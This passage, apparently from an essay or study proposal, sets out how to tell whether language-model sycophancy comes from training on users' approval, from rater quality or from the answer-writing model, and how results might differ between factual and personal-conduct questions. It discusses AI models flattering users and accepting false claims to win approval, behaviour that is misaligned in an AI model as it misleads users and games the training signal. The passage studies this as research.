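If approval is the main cause, the copy trained on users' own choices should flatter most, particularly when it knows the user's views, and a lower penalty should make it flatter more. Developers would then have good reason to pay for independent raters. If all four copies accept false claims from users and third parties about equally often, the ratings are probably not the cause, and developers should teach models to weigh evidence. If sycophancy changes only when the researchers replace the model that writes the answers, better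 raters won't help, and developers will have to choose that model more carefully.

The results could easily differ between questions of fact and questions about personal conduct. Training on users' ratings might be harmless for questions about dates and chemistry but harmful for questions about whether the user owes someone an apology. In that case, developers could keep training on ratings of factual answers and leave out ratings from users who asked for a judgment of their own behaviour.
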